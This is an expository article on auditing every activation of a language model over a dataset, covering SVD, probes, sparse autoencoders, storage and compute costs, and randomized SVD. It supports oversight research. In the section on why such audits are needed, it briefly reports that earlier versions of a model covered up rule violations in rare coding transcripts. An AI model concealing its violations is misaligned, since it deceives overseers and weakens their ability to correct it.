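# Analysing a language model's activations over a whole dataset: methods, error guarantees and use in safety audits

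## What it means to analyse every activation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers study these for evidence about what the model is doing, especially when its written output leaves that unclear. Most of this research uses samples of a few thousand passages, sometimes with only the activations for the last word of each. An exhaustive audit would instead analyse the activations for every token in a stated dataset. Whether that is feasible depends on how much computation it takes and how much information is kept when the very large table of activations is compressed.

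### From text to a table

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention step, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token separately. Each step reads a token's current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its vectors have hundreds of coordinates in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

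An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. The activations from one layer form the activation matrix, A, which has n rows, one per token, and d columns, one per coordinate. Each occurrence of a token has its own row because attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vector for "bank" after "river" differs from the vector for "bank" after "savings", so an auditor can't just analyse each vocabulary entry once.

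Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, so recording every layer once yields about 131,000 numbers per token. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the model's residual stream at two points in each layer in *Transformer Dynamics*, which doubles the count. They kept only the last token of each passage, which was sensible for their purposes, but an exhaustive audit would have to include every token.

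### Why read all of them

The main reason to analyse every activation is that some behaviours are very rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can answer safely throughout a small test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic reports that its automated monitoring found earlier versions of the model covering up rule violations in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. At a rate of one in a million, a random sample of 10,000 transcripts has about a 1% chance of containing even one case.

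That monitoring used transcripts, but there are reasons to examine the activations as well. In the same system card, Anthropic's researchers report that the activations from such episodes showed internal signs of concealment even where the model's text was ambiguous. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, adds that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes reading the text a weaker check.

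An audit that covers every activation is exhaustive only for the dataset it uses. Anthropic ran a 24-hour round of tests before letting its own staff use the model as a coding agent, and those tests missed the most concerning behaviours. The company attributes this partly to the number of transcripts, since rare behaviours take many transcripts to spot, and partly to the difficulty of imitating very long working sessions in tests. Reading every token of those tests would not have fixed the second problem.

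### A matrix worked by hand

The singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard tool for finding structure in a table like A. It finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much of the table's energy (the sum of its squared entries) lies along each. For example, a table might hold four tokens with two coordinates each: (5, 5), (4, 4), (3, 3) and (1, −1). The first three point the same way and differ only in length, while the fourth is short and perpendicular to them.

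The total energy is 50 + 32 + 18 + 2 = 102. Its square root, about 10.1, is the Frobenius norm, which measures the size of the whole table.

To find the directions, we add up the outer product of each activation with itself. The sum is the second-moment matrix, AᵀA, which is two by two however many tokens there are. For these four tokens it has 51 in both diagonal cells and 49 in the other two. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (100, 100), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2). The matrix only scales these vectors, by 100 and by 2, so they are eigenvectors of AᵀA. Their directions are also the ones that the SVD finds (the right singular vectors of A). The singular values are the square roots of the scaling factors, 10 and about 1.41. Their squares add up to the total energy, 102, so the SVD divides all of the energy between the two directions. The largest singular value, 10, is the spectral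 norm, which measures how strong the activations are along their strongest direction.

Compression means keeping the top k directions and dropping the others. With k = 1:

| Token | Activation | Rank-1 approximation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 0 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 0 |
| 4 | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | 2 |

The energy left over, 2, is the tail energy. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other table built from k directions comes closer to the original in either norm. The Frobenius error of this best approximation is the square root of the tail energy, and its spectral error is the largest singular value dropped. Both equal 1.41 in the example because only one direction was dropped. On real data the two errors differ. For example, dropping a hundred directions with singular values of 1 gives a Frobenius error of 10 and a spectral error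 of 1.

The compression completely loses the fourth token, even though it keeps 98% of the energy, which is excellent by the usual standard. Repeating each of the first three tokens a thousand times raises the figure to 99.998%, but the fourth token is still completely lost.

It also matters that the SVD covers the whole table at once. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the singular values as an effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in real use. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are rescaled to sum to one, and it is about 1.45 for the four-token table. The paper computes it for each batch of tokens and averages the results, which is a reasonable summary of the batches but can mislead about the whole dataset. If two batches each use a single direction, and the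 two directions are equally strong and at right angles, the average effective rank is 1 but the effective rank of the combined table is 2.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a fixed direction whose dot product with an activation scores the presence of a concept. Researchers usually fit one to labelled examples. The crudest method is to take the average activation of texts that show the concept and subtract the average of texts that don't. On the four tokens above, a probe along (1, −1) gives scores of 0, 0, 0 and 2, so it picks out the odd token. On the rank-1 approximation, the same probe gives every token a score of 0.

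A probe is cheap, but it needs an auditor who already knows what to look for and has examples of it.

### From principal components to dictionaries

The SVD needs no labels, and researchers adopted it early to explore activations, mostly as principal component analysis (PCA), which is the SVD of the table after subtracting the average row from every row. Subtracting the average can change the result. In the four-token table, it rotates the leading direction from 45 degrees to about 57, because the fourth token lies farthest from the average. Elhage and colleagues used PCA to show that token embeddings, the starting vectors, occupy a fairly small share of the available dimensions in larger models. Fernando and Guitchounts used it to plot the path of activations through the layers of Llama.

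The SVD can return at most d directions, all at right angles, but a model need not store its concepts that way. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes tiny networks trained to represent five features, meaning separate properties of the input, in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and discarded the rest, much as PCA would. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored extra ones at oblique angles, with some interference between them. The paper calls this superposition. If real models do the same, the principal components are blends of many features, and a feature that matters on very few tokens barely affects their directions. The paper's example of such a feature is a person with a modest public presence, whose name probably appears less than once in a million tokens.

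Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known response. An SAE learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder turns the activation into a long list of values, nearly all of them zero. Each value is the activity of one latent on that token, and each latent has its own direction. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active latents. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, says the list can be kept sparse by penalising total activity or by keeping the K largest values and setting the rest to zero. It also notes that an autoencoder can do no better than PCA if its encoder and decoder are both linear. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used four times as many latents as the activation has coordinates, which is 16,384 for Llama 3.1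 8B, and let 64 be active at once.

An early comparison favoured the dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a language model described what each direction responds to, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted the direction's activity. SAE directions scored higher than principal components fitted on the same quantity of data, though they seemed to do less well in later layers. Results like this largely moved the field to dictionaries. The move gave up a guarantee, because no theorem like Eckart–Young–Mirsky applies to a trained SAE. Two training runs from different random starts can also produce noticeably different dictionaries.

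Recent work questions whether dictionaries are needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses in one 32-billion-parameter model serve one main function. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that MLP neurons are sparse and easy to describe. If they are right, an auditor could skip the dictionary and read the neurons directly. The table would be wider, since an MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, but each column would mean something by itself. The argument is about neurons and doesn't obviously apply to the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special status. *Natural Language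 Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, in which one copy of the model describes an activation in words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

### Three questions an audit can ask

With any tool, an auditor might want to know the dominant structure of the data, which items are unusual, or whether something is absent. These questions are easy to confuse, and a method that works well for one can be useless for another.

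A bound on the total error is enough for studying dominant structure, because losing a few tokens barely changes the result, but that structure may be uninteresting. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models they studied. The cause is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect comes almost entirely from the first position in each document, and excluding that position reduces the direction's share from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the share stays at 99.7% even with the first position excluded. Delisle and Tan also trained an SAE on Qwen that explains 99.96% of the total variance but misses 33% of the variance outside the top direction. The percentage of total variance explained can therefore be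 a poor measure of how well an SAE captures the part an auditor cares about.

To find unusual items, an auditor needs a pointwise guarantee, which is an error bound that holds for every item. The squared errors in the worked example were 0, 0, 0 and 2, and they add up to the tail energy, as they always do for the SVD. Four tokens with squared errors of 0.5 each would give the same total, so the total doesn't show whether any one token has a large error. Without a pointwise guarantee, a method can meet its stated accuracy while dropping a rare direction, one that is strongly used on very few tokens.

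A claim of absence covers every token in the dataset. For a known direction and a stated dataset, we can check it simply by running the probe on every row and reporting the highest score. Someone who checked only a sample that missed the fourth token would have wrongly concluded that nothing scores above zero along (1, −1). Approximate scores can still be acceptable if they are known never to be too low, because if every token's upper bound is below the threshold, every exact score is too.

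Most of the absences that matter for safety aren't of this kind, because nobody has the direction in advance. Elhage and colleagues argued in the superposition paper that a promising way to show a model will never deliberately deceive would be to list all of its features, which is much harder than reading all of its activations. They added that we shouldn't hope to find no "deception" feature, since a model that represents the world has to represent deception too. They thought it might be workable to claim instead that such features take no part in particular circuits, the pathways through which a model computes its behaviour. Whether that is true depends on how later layers use a direction, which the activation matrix of a single layer doesn't show.

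## What an exhaustive pass would cost

To read every activation, an auditor has to run the model over the whole dataset and either store the activations or reduce them to something smaller. Several groups have reported the resources this requires, though for datasets much smaller than large models' training sets.

### One layer of a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company recorded activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's open model with about a trillion parameters, over a dataset of 3 billion tokens. The activations filled about 33 terabytes after compression. Goodfire used them to train a sparse autoencoder. Training one for a model of this size requires billions of tokens.

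The main obstacle was speed. Goodfire's example of a naive rate is 100 tokens per second, at which 3 billion tokens take about a year. The company therefore built on SGLang, an open-source inference server (software that runs a model for many requests at once and keeps the GPUs busy). Inference servers get much of their speed by rearranging the work, which makes activations hard to collect. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list and cuts long documents into chunks that it processes separately. It also splits each layer's work across eight GPUs, so at many points no single GPU holds a complete activation.

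Goodfire kept its changes to SGLang small in two ways. First, it recorded activations only during prefill, when the model processes many tokens of existing text in parallel. Decoding, when the model generates new text, is much slower because each token depends on the one before. An auditor can still study text the model has generated by feeding it back in. Second, Goodfire recorded each activation just after the layer's MLP output was added to the residual stream. The GPUs have already combined their partial results by then, so the full vector is available without further communication.

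The activations then leave the GPU in steps, so that the model never has to wait for a disk:

1. The GPU copies each batch of activations into a reserved part of its own memory, which is fast.
2. The server puts a short record in a queue, noting where the copy is, which text it came from and how to tell when the copy is complete.
3. A separate thread on the CPU reads the queue and moves the activations into the computer's main memory.
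4. A writer thread sorts the mixed batches back into documents, labels every activation with its document and position, compresses the result and writes it to disk.

The labels matter to an auditor because a suspicious activation is of little use if nobody can find the text behind it.

A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second this way, so the whole job would take about six hours on ten machines. That is roughly 480 GPU-hours, or under $1,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

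Capturing activations during decoding is much harder. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) saved activations while several open models wrote their answers. This slowed generation substantially, and the local runs took from several weeks to months and produced about 3 TB of stored results. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that interpretability methods remain largely incompatible with realistic multi-GPU inference above 10 billion parameters. Goodfire's pipeline is an exception, at least for text that already exists.

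### How much researchers have stored

The largest reported collections of activations come from Google DeepMind, which trained and released sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports saving about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 petabytes (PB, a thousand terabytes or TB). These came from three places in every layer of two models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, plus a few layers of a larger one. The activations from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 TB for 8 billion tokens. The successor to *Gemma Scope*, *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), reports about 110 PB of stored data but does not say how much of it is activations.

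In addition to storage, the first Gemma Scope needed more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) puts the total at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B. By a rough count, running the Gemma models over the text took about 2% of the project's computation, and nearly all the rest went into training the dictionaries.

Smaller projects run into the same problem when they keep every layer. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) stored activations from all 61 layers of both DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, each layer 7,168 wide, at between 10 and 100 token positions per example. This took about 50 megabytes per example and about 1 TB in total. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) estimated that two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters would require up to 1.57 TB, even with only two positions per prompt, and extracted the activations in stages instead of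 storing them all at once.

### Scaling up to the training set

The text a model learned from is one natural target for an exhaustive audit. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the figures needed to estimate the resources this would take. The model has 61 layers with 7,168 coordinates each, and its developers trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative sub-networks and sends each token through only a few, so each token uses about 32.6 billion of the 1.04 trillion parameters.

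That training set is about 5,200 times larger than Goodfire's dataset. At the same 11 kilobytes per token, one layer's activations would fill about 170 PB, more than everything Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2. All 61 layers would fill about 10 exabytes (1 EB is 1,000 PB). At Goodfire's speed, the run would take about 2.5 million GPU-hours.

We can compare that number with the compute used in training. A forward pass, in which the model reads text and makes its predictions, takes about two operations per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and *CWM* (2025) both derive this count, which makes a forward pass about a third of training compute. For Kimi K2, a forward pass takes 65 billion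 operations per token, or about 10²⁴ for the whole training set.

Yet 2.5 million GPU-hours is close to what a complete training run takes. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining that model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion active parameters, took 2.66 million GPU-hours. If Kimi K2 ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's training did, one forward pass over its training set would take about 0.8 million GPU-hours, roughly a third of what Goodfire's pipeline would need.

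Other measurements confirm that there is room for improvement. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives the speed of DeepSeek's own service on H800 GPUs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), written by SGLang's developers, reports 52,300 input tokens per second on eight H100 GPUs. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports four times that speed per GPU on newer hardware with low-precision arithmetic.

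| Measurement | Input tokens per second per GPU | GPU-hours for 15.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, Kimi K2 Thinking, saving one layer | 1,750 | 2.5 million |
| DeepSeek's service, H800 | 4,026 | 1.1 million |
| LMSYS, DeepSeek, H100 | 6,540 | 0.66 million |
| LMSYS, DeepSeek, GB200 | 26,156 | 0.16 million |

Only the first row includes saving activations, and the others are for a slightly different model, so it is uncertain how many GPU-hours a well-optimised audit would need. The number is probably well below 2.5 million. Long documents would raise it, because each token attends to more earlier tokens. By the standard formula, attention adds about 5% to the compute for Kimi K2's forward pass at 4,096 tokens, the length used for most of its training. At 128,000 tokens, which is closer to the length of a long agent transcript, attention nearly triples the total.

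Computation isn't a decisive obstacle for a company that can afford to train such a model, since even the slowest row costs about $5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Storage is harder. Lieberum and colleagues found that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again, and they expected this to hold for other models. But their comparison suits a project that trains many dictionaries, one layer at a time. A single forward pass produces activations for all 61 layers of Kimi K2, and storing these 10 EB is cheaper than regenerating them for another $5 million only if a terabyte costs less than about 50 cents for the whole period, which is far below ordinary cloud prices. For one layer, the break-even point is about $29 per terabyte, which is much more realistic.

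Lieberum and colleagues also list conditions that favour regenerating activations over storing them, including a hard limit on disk space, slow disks, and knowing the exact settings of the analysis in advance. An audit that computes a fixed set of statistics meets the last condition.

Many audits would use much less text. If a behaviour occurs in one transcript in a million, the rate Anthropic gave as an upper limit for some cover-ups, an auditor needs about 3 million transcripts for a 95% chance of having at least one case. At 10,000 tokens each, they contain 30 billion tokens, ten times as many as Goodfire's run. Processing them would cost about $10,000 in GPU time. The activations would take up 330 TB for one layer or 20 PB for all layers, slightly less than Google DeepMind stored in 2024.

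### An exact summary that needs no storage

An auditor who wants the singular value decomposition doesn't need to keep the activations. The second-moment matrix AᵀA is a sum over tokens, so a program can add each token's contribution as the model produces it and then discard the activation. For the four-token table, the program starts with a two-by-two matrix of zeros, and the first token, (5, 5), adds 25 to every cell. The second brings every cell to 41 and the third to 50. The fourth, (1, −1), adds 1 to the diagonal cells and subtracts 1 from the other two, which gives the 51s and 49s found earlier. The order of the tokens makes no difference, and machines that work on separate parts of a dataset can add their matrices at the end.

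Each update multiplies every coordinate of the activation by every other coordinate and adds the products to the running total, which takes 2d² operations. For Kimi K2, that is about 103 million operations per token per layer, or 6.3 billion per token for all 61 layers. The forward pass takes 65 billion operations per token, so the updates add about 10%. Since the matrix is symmetric, computing only half of it can reduce this to about 5%.

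The matrix for one layer has 51 million entries and takes up about 0.2 gigabytes (GB) in 32-bit numbers. The matrices for all 61 layers replace 10 EB of activations and take up about 12.5 GB, which fits on one modern GPU. Finding their eigenvectors after the pass takes little compute compared with the pass itself.

These figures count operations, and the time a real run takes could be split differently. If the model runs in 8-bit arithmetic and the update in 16-bit, the update takes a larger share of the time than of the operations. But an update over a large batch is one big matrix multiplication, which GPUs do efficiently, whereas Goodfire's forward pass used only a fraction of its hardware's probable capacity.

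The approach should need relatively less compute as models grow, if they grow as Moonshot's have. Kimi K2's 2026 successor has the same width as K2, with 93 layers and 104 billion active parameters, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. Its forward pass takes about three times as much compute as K2's, while the updates take only 50% more. The updates' share of the compute falls to about 5%, before any saving from symmetry.

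The result is exact for questions about dominant structure. It gives every singular value and right singular vector, and therefore the tail energy for every k. It also gives the total energy along any direction, including directions the auditor thinks of later. Keeping a running sum of the activations, which takes almost no extra compute, makes it possible to calculate the principal components as well.

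However, like the tail energy, it gives no information about individual tokens. A table with two tokens at about (4.04, 3.04) and two at about (3.04, 4.04) has the same 51s and 49s as the original, but its scores along (1, −1) are 1, 1, −1 and −1 instead of 0, 0, 0 and 2.

The same pass can fill this gap for directions that the auditor already has. Scoring a token against 1,000 linear probes at every layer of Kimi K2 adds little more than 1% to the compute of the forward pass. The program can keep each probe's highest score and a list of the tokens that produced its top few hundred scores. These records are enough to check a claim that no token in the dataset scores highly along a known direction.

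Directions that come out of the analysis itself require a second pass, because the auditor knows the top k directions only after the first. During the second pass, the program can compute exactly how much of each activation lies outside those directions and keep a list of the worst cases. The extra arithmetic is negligible for a hundred directions, but the model has to process the whole dataset again, so the total compute roughly doubles.

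### Where exactness becomes too expensive

Analysing one matrix per layer misses relationships between layers. A model may build up a single feature over several layers, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) warns that studying each layer separately can then give an incomplete picture. The obvious remedy is to join a token's activations from all the layers into one long vector.

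For Kimi K2, that vector has about 437,000 coordinates. The second-moment matrix grows with the square of the width, so it needs about 765 GB. A group of GPUs could hold that, but each update takes 382 billion operations, about six times as many as the forward pass. Over the full training set, the updates take twice the compute of pretraining, or about the same if the code exploits the matrix's symmetry. Sketching algorithms, which keep a much smaller approximate summary, become attractive at this scale.

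Some compromises take less compute and stay exact. Recording only how each layer relates to the next adds about another tenth of the forward pass's compute. Joining just four layers takes about 2.5% and needs a 3.3 GB matrix.

The same quadratic growth occurs in dictionaries such as crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on several layers at once. McDougall and colleagues report that a crosscoder's parameter count and naive computation both grow with the square of the number of layers. They reduced the growth in computation to roughly linear by using the fact that few latents are active at a time. This doesn't work for the second-moment matrix, because nearly all the coordinates of an activation are nonzero.

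Even SAEs of ordinary size can take more compute than the model itself when an auditor applies them to every layer. At Kimi K2's width, the encoder of an SAE with 131,000 latents, a common size in Gemma Scope, would need about 1.9 billion operations per token. That is 3% of the compute in the model's full forward pass, so encoding all 61 layers would take about 1.8 times as much compute as the forward pass.

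Then there is the question of what to keep for each token. Compressed records are much smaller than activations, but 15.5 trillion of anything adds up:

| What the auditor keeps | One layer | All 61 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, compressed as in Goodfire's run | 170 PB | 10 EB |
| 64 active SAE latents per token, 4 bytes each | 4 PB | 240 PB |
| 100 SVD coordinates per token, 2 bytes each | 3 PB | 190 PB |
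| One probe score per token, 2 bytes | 31 TB | 1.9 PB |
| Second-moment matrix | 0.2 GB | 12.5 GB |

An auditor would want the options in the middle rows for searching the data later with new questions, but at full scale these are infeasible for nearly everyone. Storing individual probe scores is feasible, but the auditor can use them only for questions they had thought of before computing the scores.

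Some analyses produce records larger than the activation. A lens, for example, translates an activation from a middle layer into a prediction of the next token, with one number for every entry in the vocabulary. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) projects that comparing full predictions for a batch of 262,144 tokens would take 235 GB of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters. Scoring only a small subset of the vocabulary reduces this to between 0.9 and 2.8 GB.

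Per-example gradients are the most extreme case. A gradient shows how each parameter would have to change for the model to predict a given text better, and researchers use gradients to trace a behaviour back to the training examples behind it. A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters. Kimi K2's developers spread its weights and a single buffer for adding up gradients over 256 GPUs. Together these take about 6 TB, of which the buffer takes about 4 TB. The training set contains nearly 4 billion sequences of 4,096 tokens, so keeping one gradient for each would take about 16 billion TB. The second-moment trick fails too, because the matrix would have about 10²⁴ entries. Researchers working at this scale therefore have to compress the per-example gradients or use only some of the parameters.

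### Saving on precision and layers

The simplest way to save storage is to use fewer bits per number. Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations in 32-bit precision, but found that running the model and the SAEs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, made a negligible difference to how well the SAEs worked. Storing 16-bit activations would have halved their 20 pebibytes. Goodfire's files, at 11 kilobytes per token, are already smaller than the 14.3 kilobytes that Kimi K2's coordinates take at 16 bits.

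Storing activations in eight bits would halve the uncompressed size again. *Kimi K2* reports storing some intermediate values in FP8, an 8-bit format, during training, with no measurable harm in small experiments. It avoided computing in FP8 because early tests suggested this could hurt performance. The DeepSeek developers warn that a few very large values can badly damage accuracy, because scaling the data to fit them into the format's limited range leaves less precision for the other values. They therefore gave every group of 128 coordinates its own scale. Many language models have massive activations, so the same precaution makes sense for an audit.

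Rounding can matter to an auditor even when it barely changes a model's predictions. Rounding to FP8 shifts a coordinate by up to about 6%. If these errors behave like random noise, they add roughly one ten-millionth of the total energy to each of Kimi K2's 7,168 directions. A direction that the model uses at ordinary strength on one token in a billion carries about a hundredth of that energy. That token's stored activations could still give a clear probe score, but the direction would be very hard to find in the second-moment matrix.

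A streaming sum is also exact only up to the precision of its arithmetic. The DeepSeek developers found that FP8 multiplication on H800 GPUs keeps only about 14 bits while adding up products, which produced errors of nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 terms. They fixed this by moving the partial sums into 32-bit numbers after every 128 terms. An audit over trillions of tokens needs more precision than that, because a 32-bit total stops responding to single tokens once it is about 17 million times larger than what each one adds. The program should therefore sum each batch first and keep the running totals in 64-bit numbers. This doubles the memory for Kimi K2's matrices to 25 GB, which is still modest.

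Reading fewer layers saves much more storage than reducing precision. McDougall and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on every layer of the Gemma 3 models, but trained the widest SAEs and the crosscoders at only four depths (25%, 50%, 65% and 85%). Storing activations from four layers of Kimi K2 for the full training set would take about 680 PB, instead of 10 EB for every layer. The saving in computation is smaller, because the model must run all the earlier layers to reach a later one. An auditor who reads nothing beyond 65% depth can stop there and save about a third of the forward pass.

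Some evidence suggests that neighbouring layers are redundant. When McDougall and colleagues combined SAEs from different layers to initialise a crosscoder, they kept picking latents that represented more or less the same concept. But a result from four layers does not establish what happens in the other 57, and an auditor would miss a feature that appears and disappears between two recorded depths. Newer designs make the choice of layers harder. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that Kimi K3 replaces the standard residual connections with a mechanism called Attention Residuals. An auditor of that model would first have to decide what counts as the activation at a given layer.

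## Randomized SVD when the data can be read more than once

An auditor can compute an exact SVD of one layer's activations from their second-moment matrix, which takes little more compute than running the model. This is impractical for very wide tables, such as the one that joins all 61 layers of Kimi K2 into vectors of 437,000 coordinates. Randomized SVD finds the leading directions of such a table without building the second-moment matrix. In its usual form, though, it must read the data at least twice, and if the activations are too large to store, each reading means running the model again.

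### The algorithm

Halko, Martinsson and Tropp set out the standard version in *Finding structure with randomness* (2009). The auditor chooses k, the number of directions wanted, and p, a number of spare ones (the oversampling). For a table with far more tokens than coordinates, it is best to apply the method to the transposed table, which gives these steps:

1. Multiply by a random test matrix. For each token, the program draws k + p random numbers from a normal distribution, multiplies the activation by each of them, and adds the results to k + p running totals. Each total is a random mixture of every activation in the dataset, and the strongest directions tend to dominate it.
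2. Orthonormalize. The program turns the totals into k + p perpendicular directions of length one.
3. Project. It reads the data again and takes the dot product of each activation with each of these directions, which leaves k + p numbers per token.
4. Factor the small matrix. The program doesn't need to store the projected numbers, because it can add up their second-moment matrix, which has only k + p rows and columns. The eigenvectors of that matrix show how to rotate the directions from step 2 into approximate singular vectors.

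The four-token table from earlier has activations (5, 5), (4, 4), (3, 3) and (1, −1). Suppose the random numbers for one total are 1, −0.5, 1 and 0.5. The total is then (6.5, 5.5), which points close to the true leading direction, (1, 1). Keeping only the direction of this total loses 2.68 units of energy, compared with 2 for the best possible direction.

A single total can also point in a poor direction by chance. For example, the random numbers 0.5, −1.2, 0.8 and 1.5 nearly cancel the three large activations and give (1.6, −1.4), which loses 99.6 of the 102 units. The spare directions are meant to protect against such draws.

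For the joined layers of Kimi K2 with k + p = 120, the first step takes about 105 million operations per token, or 0.16% of the model's forward pass. The running totals fit in 0.2 GB, whereas the full second-moment matrix needs 765 GB. Nearly all the extra computation comes from running the model a second time. For layers analysed separately, computing the exact matrices takes less computation than a second run, since all 61 together add only about 10% to one run.

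### What the theorems promise

Halko and colleagues prove that when the algorithm keeps k + p directions, its expected Frobenius error is at most √(1 + k/(p − 1)) times the error of the best approximation with k directions. For k = 100, this factor is about 2.5 when p = 20 and about 1.4 when p = 101, though the second case compares 201 computed directions with the best 100.

The bound on the expected spectral error has two parts:

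(1 + √(k/(p − 1))) × σₖ₊₁ + (e√(k + p)/p) × √(tail energy)

Here σₖ₊₁ is the largest singular value that the best approximation drops, and e is about 2.718. For k = 100, the two multipliers are 3.3 and 1.5 when p = 20, and 2 and 0.38 when p = 101. The second part of the bound is the problem for wide tables, because it grows with the combined energy of the thousands of weaker directions, while the best approximation has a spectral error of only σₖ₊₁.

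These are averages over the algorithm's random numbers, and they assume nothing about the activations. A single run can do worse, but with p = 20 the chance that its spectral error exceeds 43σₖ₊₁ plus 4.2 times the square root of the tail energy is at most about 1 in 80 million.

Whether the guarantee is useful depends on the size of the tail. In terms of energy, the Frobenius factor is 6.3 with p = 20 and 2 with p = 101. If the best 100 directions miss 10% of the energy, the algorithm misses at most 63% on average with p = 20 and 20% with p = 101. If they miss 50%, both bounds are useless, because they are at least 100% and no method can lose more than that.

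### What the spectra of real activations look like

Published measurements suggest that the tail is large. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 10 million activations each from the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The effective rank was about 90% of the 4,096 dimensions for the residual stream, similar for MLP outputs, and about 60% for attention outputs. They also replaced the activations with low-rank approximations and measured how well the model still predicted text. Recovering 99% of the performance lost by zeroing out the activations took 39% of the dimensions for attention outputs but 97% for the residual stream.

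These numbers seem inconsistent with Delisle and Tan's finding that one direction can hold most of the variance. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, that direction holds 5% of the variance at the embedding, 93% in a middle layer and 6% after the final normalization. Much of the difference probably arises because Wang and colleagues excluded outliers, the very large activations, before computing the spectrum. An auditor could therefore report either that one direction explains nearly all the variance or that almost every direction matters, depending on whether they exclude outliers.

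*Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) measured how fast the energy falls from one direction to the next in models of up to 3.57 billion parameters. In the tail, the energy of the jth direction was roughly proportional to j^(−α), with α about 1 or somewhat less. This fits the result for Llama, since α = 0.7 gives an effective rank of about 90%.

If the energy in one layer of Kimi K2 fell exactly as 1/j, where j is a direction's rank, the top 100 of its 7,168 directions would hold 55% of it. If it fell as 1/j^0.8, they would hold about a third. In the 1/j case, the bound for k = 100 and p = 20 guarantees nothing. But the same 120 totals also satisfy the theorem for k = 15 and p = 105, which limits the expected loss to 74% of the energy. This guarantee is valid but weak, since keeping the best 100 directions would lose only 45%.

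Joining layers makes the activation vector wider, which can reduce the share of energy in the leading directions. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) notes that this share stops depending on width only when the decay exponent is above 2. With an exponent of 1, the top 100 directions of a 437,000-coordinate vector hold 38% of the energy.

An auditor can't safely assume that a similar model has the same spectrum either. Liu and colleagues found that training runs with different batch sizes reached the same loss with systematically different spectra. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* reports that the spectrum becomes steeper, then flatter, then steeper again during training. Fine-tuning on example answers flattened it, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks made it steeper. Size may help, since *Universal Properties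 of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* reports that larger models use a smaller fraction of their feed-forward dimensions, although it averages over batches.

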